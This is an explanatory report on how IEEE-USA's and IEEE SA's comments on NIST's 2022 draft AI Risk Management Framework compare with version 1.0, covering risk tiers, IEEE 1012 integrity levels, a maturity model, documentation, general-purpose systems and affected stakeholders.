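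In *Crosswalk Documents*, NIST also lists 12 crosswalks, which are tables matching parts of the framework to parts of another document. Five concern ISO or ISO/IEC standards, and others cover guidance from Singapore, Japan and South Korea. None concerns an IEEE standard, but IEEE may be as responsible for that as NIST, because outside organizations supplied most of the crosswalks and can ask NIST to list more. Among other conditions, NIST requires the other document to be available online for free. This could be an obstacle for standards that IEEE sells, though it has not kept ISO/IEC standards off the list.

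## Four requests from IEEE-USA on the 2022 draft

Besides its comment on conflicts of interest, IEEE-USA made four requests in Attachment A. It asked for stricter risk management for systems that can do more harm, written records of how organizations weigh risks, separate guidance on general-purpose systems, and recognition that the people an AI system makes decisions about are not just members of the general public.

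### Tiers for organizations or for systems

In its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), NIST proposed Implementation Tiers, which would help an organization judge whether its processes, tools and staff were sufficient to manage its AI risks. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks already had similar tiers. NIST left the AI tiers out of the initial draft but said it might add them later if stakeholders found them helpful.

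IEEE-USA called the tiers "appropriate and necessary" but was unsure that NIST was planning the right kind. NIST's tiers would grade organizations, while IEEE-USA wanted to grade systems by their effect on people. It suggested the strictest risk management for systems that affect life, well-being or liberty, and another level for those that affect "substantial opportunity". For example, a bank with excellent procedures would rank high on NIST's scale whether it used AI to sort mail or to decide on mortgages, but IEEE-USA's scale would require more scrutiny for the mortgage system than for the mail sorter.

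IEEE-USA recommended IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, as a model. According to IEEE's summary of the latest edition (2024), verification checks that a product meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need. A tool that correctly calculates the score its designers specified passes verification, but it fails validation if the score is a poor guide to the decision users have to make.

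The amount of checking depends on the integrity level. IEEE's *System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (2016) identifies the minimum tasks for each of the four levels. According to Sumability's brief summary, *New IEEE Standard Outlines Risk-Based Approach for AI Regulation*, the level depends on how bad the consequences of a failure would be and how likely they are. The summary also mentions the standard's emphasis on independent review.

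Here is how the idea might apply to three AI tools. The levels are illustrative and do not come from IEEE.

- A sentencing tool estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. A mistake could cost someone years of liberty, so the tool might belong at level 4, the highest. A team independent of the developer would check the data, the code and the error rates for different groups, and would repeat the work after each major update.
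- A hiring tool ranks job applicants. A mistake could cost someone a job, though they can usually apply elsewhere, so level 3 might be enough. If most employers in a field used the same tool, one flaw could shut a person out of the whole field, which would be a reason to raise the level.
- A film recommender might be at level 1, because a bad suggestion wastes an evening at most. The developer's ordinary tests would probably do.

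Version 1.0 has no tiers, but NIST accepted the reasoning behind IEEE-USA's request. The framework calls for "the most thorough risk management process" for the highest risks and for safety risks that could cause serious injury or death. Where life and liberty are at stake, it asks developers and deployers to consider adjusting their transparency and accountability practices in proportion. A new subcategory, Govern 1.3, asks organizations to have a way to determine how much risk management they need.

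NIST accepted IEEE-USA's principle that the amount of work should depend on the risk, but not the mechanism for enforcing it. Under IEEE 1012, choosing a level commits an organization to a minimum set of tasks, whereas NIST sets no minimum. Under Govern 1.3, the amount of work also depends on the organization's own risk tolerance, so a company that tolerates more risk to defendants could justify doing less. NIST probably found fixed tiers unattractive because it wanted a catalog of outcomes rather than uniform requirements. IEEE-USA continued to promote the standard, and in August 2023 it published a 22-page guide, *Practical Strategies for Regulation and Risk Management from the IEEE1012 Standard* (Matthews, 2023).

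### The 2024 maturity model

In July 2024 IEEE-USA published another guide, *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance* by Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024). A maturity model describes stages an organization can follow to improve its practices. Five of the guide's six authors, including Matthews, had presented the method earlier that year in *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024).

IEEE-USA was responding to a gap between what companies promised and what they did. In earlier research, Dotan and co-authors found that 76 percent of the large companies they studied reported AI ethics commitments, staff or thought leadership in 2022, but only 9 percent reported documenting their data and models, and 2 percent reported keeping an incident log.

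The questionnaire in the earlier paper has 60 statements, grouped into nine topics, that together cover every subcategory of NIST's framework. One statement is "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to our AI systems". Evaluators can score all the statements or just the nine topics, and they skip statements that do not yet apply, such as those about monitoring when a system is still being designed.

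Evaluators rate the organization low, medium or high on three things: how much of the relevant NIST guidance it covers, how robust its activities are, and how diverse the people are whose input it seeks. Robust activities are regular, systematic and well resourced, among other things. A low rating is worth one point, a medium two and a high three, and the total determines a score from 1 to 5:

| Total points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
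|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose a company tests all its systems for bias every quarter under a written policy but consults only its own engineers. It might rate high on coverage and robustness and low on diversity of input, for a total of seven points and a score of 3. Evaluators must give evidence for each score. They can average the scores by function, which may show, for example, that a company is strong on Govern and weak on everything else because it has written policies but does not follow them.

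This is closer to the tiers NIST dropped than to the ones IEEE-USA had asked for. Dotan and colleagues took their idea of robustness from the tiers in NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. Evaluators can score each AI system separately, but the scale is the same for a sentencing tool as for a film recommender, and the scoring does not require the sentencing tool to reach a 5. Dotan and colleagues wanted a model that would suit all AI systems, not only high-risk ones.

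The model also measures what organizations do about risk, not whether those efforts work. Dotan and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well while its systems cause harm, and they expect evaluators to differ widely in what they accept as evidence.

### Records and red lines

IEEE-USA observed that NIST's draft left each organization to make a "subjective calculus" about which risks to address and which to neglect. It said NIST should "require" organizations to document this process under the third and fourth categories of Map, so that there would be a record of how they evaluated and managed risks. It did not ask NIST to prescribe a method.

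The framework is voluntary, so NIST can recommend documentation as an outcome but cannot require it. The table compares the initial draft with version 1.0, as given in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

| Subject | Initial draft | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | "examined" | "examined and documented" |
| Costs of errors | "examined" | "examined and documented" |
| Intended scope of use | "specified and narrowed to the extent possible" | "specified and documented" |
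| Likelihood of harm | "understood" | "identified and documented", together with its magnitude |
| Whether benefits outweigh risks | An outcome under Map, ideally judged by independent experts | No equivalent under Map |

Only one of the 16 Map subcategories in the initial draft mentioned documentation, compared with 15 of 18 in version 1.0. In its wording, NIST therefore gave IEEE-USA more than it asked for. However, NIST also added documentation throughout the Measure function, which IEEE-USA had not mentioned, so it may have been making a general drafting decision rather than responding to this letter.

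An organization could follow version 1.0 and still not record what IEEE-USA most wanted to see, its reasons for deciding whether development or deployment should proceed. The organization writes down the benefits, the costs, the likely impacts and, under Manage, the risks that remain. But Manage 1.1, the subcategory on whether to proceed, does not include recording the reasons. A reader of the record might learn that a lender knew its system rejected too many good applicants, but not why the lender thought this acceptable.

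IEEE-USA's later paper, *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), recommended that the US government require organizations to conduct AI audits that document how automated decision systems affect people inside and outside the organization.

In the comment requesting records, IEEE-USA also asked NIST to suggest how organizations should decide whether to deploy a system at all. The guidance might include "red lines" for technologies that could have severe and long-term effects on society. IEEE SA also wanted organizations to consider, before design began, whether allowing a system to exist was itself a risk.

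The initial draft already covered part of this request. NIST wrote that when a system poses unacceptable risks, the question is whether anyone should design, develop or deploy it at all, rather than how to manage it better. In version 1.0, NIST instead instructed organizations to safely stop developing and deploying any system that is already doing severe harm, is about to do significant harm or poses a catastrophic risk, until they can manage the risks well enough.

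That is firmer than the draft, but it is a rule for pausing, whereas a red line normally forbids something outright. NIST names no forbidden uses. It also declines to prescribe risk tolerance, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same surveillance system while both following the framework. Naming forbidden uses would have been awkward in guidance meant for every sector and country. NIST could more easily have offered criteria for identifying them, such as whether the harm is reversible, and IEEE-USA's wording allowed for that.

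### General-purpose systems

In April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, IEEE-USA wrote that systems capable of many tasks were "slowly, but surely" entering discussions of AI governance. It asked NIST for guidance on evaluating these systems, sometimes called foundation models, because they must handle unpredictable inputs and have different capabilities from systems built for one task.

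General-purpose models are harder to evaluate because tests are normally designed for a particular purpose. A developer can test a tumor detector on scans for which doctors know the right answer. The developer of a general-purpose language model does not know whether a customer will use it to write poems, summarize medical records or screen job applicants, and a good result on one task may be a poor predictor of performance on another.

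Researchers at UC Berkeley made a similar point two months after IEEE-USA. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), they recommended a profile for increasingly general-purpose AI, either in versions of the framework after 1.0 or in supplementary publications.

It did not. NIST refers to the subject in several places in version 1.0 but gives no separate method of evaluation:

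- It warns that failures are harder to predict in large pre-trained models, which developers train on broad data before adapting them to particular tasks.
- It notes that a company deploying such a model may not realize that its use carries risks the original developer did not foresee.
- It asks organizations to monitor the pre-trained models they build on.
- It gives the use of large language models as an example of what a future profile might cover.
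- It says that existing guidance could not deal with the risks of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content.

In the Map function, NIST still asks organizations to specify the tasks a system will support and the scope of its application. This suits the tumor detector much better than the language model. NIST did drop the draft's advice to narrow the scope as far as possible. That advice would have made little sense for a system valued for its breadth.

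The generative AI profile of July 2024 came much closer to the request. NIST uses "generative AI" there mostly to mean generative foundation models, so the profile covers much of what IEEE-USA had in mind. It describes 12 risks, including confabulation (confident false statements) and easier access to information about weapons, and suggests just over 200 actions linked to the framework's subcategories. It also warns that tests before release may not reflect how people will use a model, and discusses field testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

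The profile appeared 27 months after the letter. By then ChatGPT had made the subject hard to ignore, and an October 2023 executive order had called for the profile, so there is little reason to credit IEEE-USA with it. The request does suggest that IEEE-USA saw the problem early.

In January 2025 NIST issued a second draft of separate guidelines on the misuse of foundation models. They cover how developers can anticipate, measure and limit deliberate harm, which is only part of the evaluation IEEE-USA wanted. The profile NIST proposed in April 2026 covers a sector, critical infrastructure, rather than a type of model. NIST could still add general-purpose systems to the main framework in the revision now under way.

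### People affected by AI decisions

The initial draft included a diagram of four stakeholder groups. According to IEEE-USA, the diagram put developers in the inner circle and those who buy or operate a system in the next. People subject to a system's decisions, it said, appeared only in the outer circle, as part of the general public. IEEE-USA asked NIST to separate these people from the general public, since many members of the public may never be affected by a given system. For example, someone denied a mortgage by an algorithm has a different interest in it from a neighbor who has never applied for one.

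NIST had separated them in its December concept paper, which listed people who might experience harm or inequities from AI as an audience of their own and "a key motivating factor" for the guidance. IEEE-USA was therefore asking NIST to restore a distinction that had been lost in the March draft.

NIST restored the separation between affected people and the general public in version 1.0. It replaced the circles of stakeholders with a chart of "AI actors" at each stage of a system's life, and it described "affected individuals/communities" and the general public in separate entries in an appendix. NIST says there that affected people do not necessarily interact with the system, so the term covers the mortgage applicant. The separation is not complete, because NIST kept the draft's description of the general public as the group most likely to experience AI's impacts directly.

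The change also extends to the subcategories in Version 1.0. Measure 3.3 covers processes through which end users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes. Measure 1.3 has organizations consult affected communities about assessments, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An organization can therefore recognize the applicant as a separate stakeholder and still decide not to consult them.

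NIST met this request most fully, though other organizations had raised the same concern. IEEE SA asked NIST to distinguish direct from indirect stakeholders. Avanade pointed out that pedestrians in the path of a driverless car are not its users.

### IEEE SA's requests on risk, shutdown and redress

In Attachment B, IEEE SA objected that the draft defined risk too narrowly, as the extent to which something might be "negatively influenced" by an event. It noted that ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, allows the effects of uncertainty to be good or bad. IEEE SA also wanted the definition to account for severity. In version 1.0, NIST defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the "magnitude or degree" of its consequences, which can be positive or negative.

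Most of that definition came from the concept paper, where NIST had used the phrase "composite measure" and recognized that consequences can be positive. NIST then dropped both from the initial draft's definition. IEEE SA may have encouraged NIST to restore them, but it did not supply the wording. The words "magnitude or degree" were not in the concept paper, and they fit IEEE SA's point about severity.

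IEEE SA made four other requests that NIST met to varying degrees.

- **Environment.** IEEE SA wanted environmental sustainability to be a tenet of the framework and energy use to be part of risk assessment. NIST added a subcategory, Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and managing AI models, but did not make sustainability one of the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The subcategory does not mention climate change, so it might survive the White House's instruction to remove references to that subject.
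- **Decommissioning.** The draft treated shutting a system down mainly as a way to deal with risk. IEEE SA replied that a shutdown creates risks too, because people and other systems may have come to depend on the AI, and because regulators may need its records afterward. NIST added Govern 1.7, on phasing out systems safely and without increasing risks. This is a close match, although NIST does not mention dependency or records there.
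- **Whistleblowing.** IEEE SA asked for a category under Govern on internal whistleblowing. Version 1.0 has none, though it encourages a "safety-first mindset" and information sharing. NIST put the idea in the Playbook instead, where it suggests protecting insiders who report serious problems with AI systems.
- **Redress.** IEEE SA also wanted Govern to cover redress for people outside the organization whom AI harms. The draft already provided for appeals under Manage, and NIST added the appeals in Measure 3.3. An appeal may get a wrong mortgage decision reversed, but NIST does not say what the lender owes an applicant who has meanwhile lost the house.
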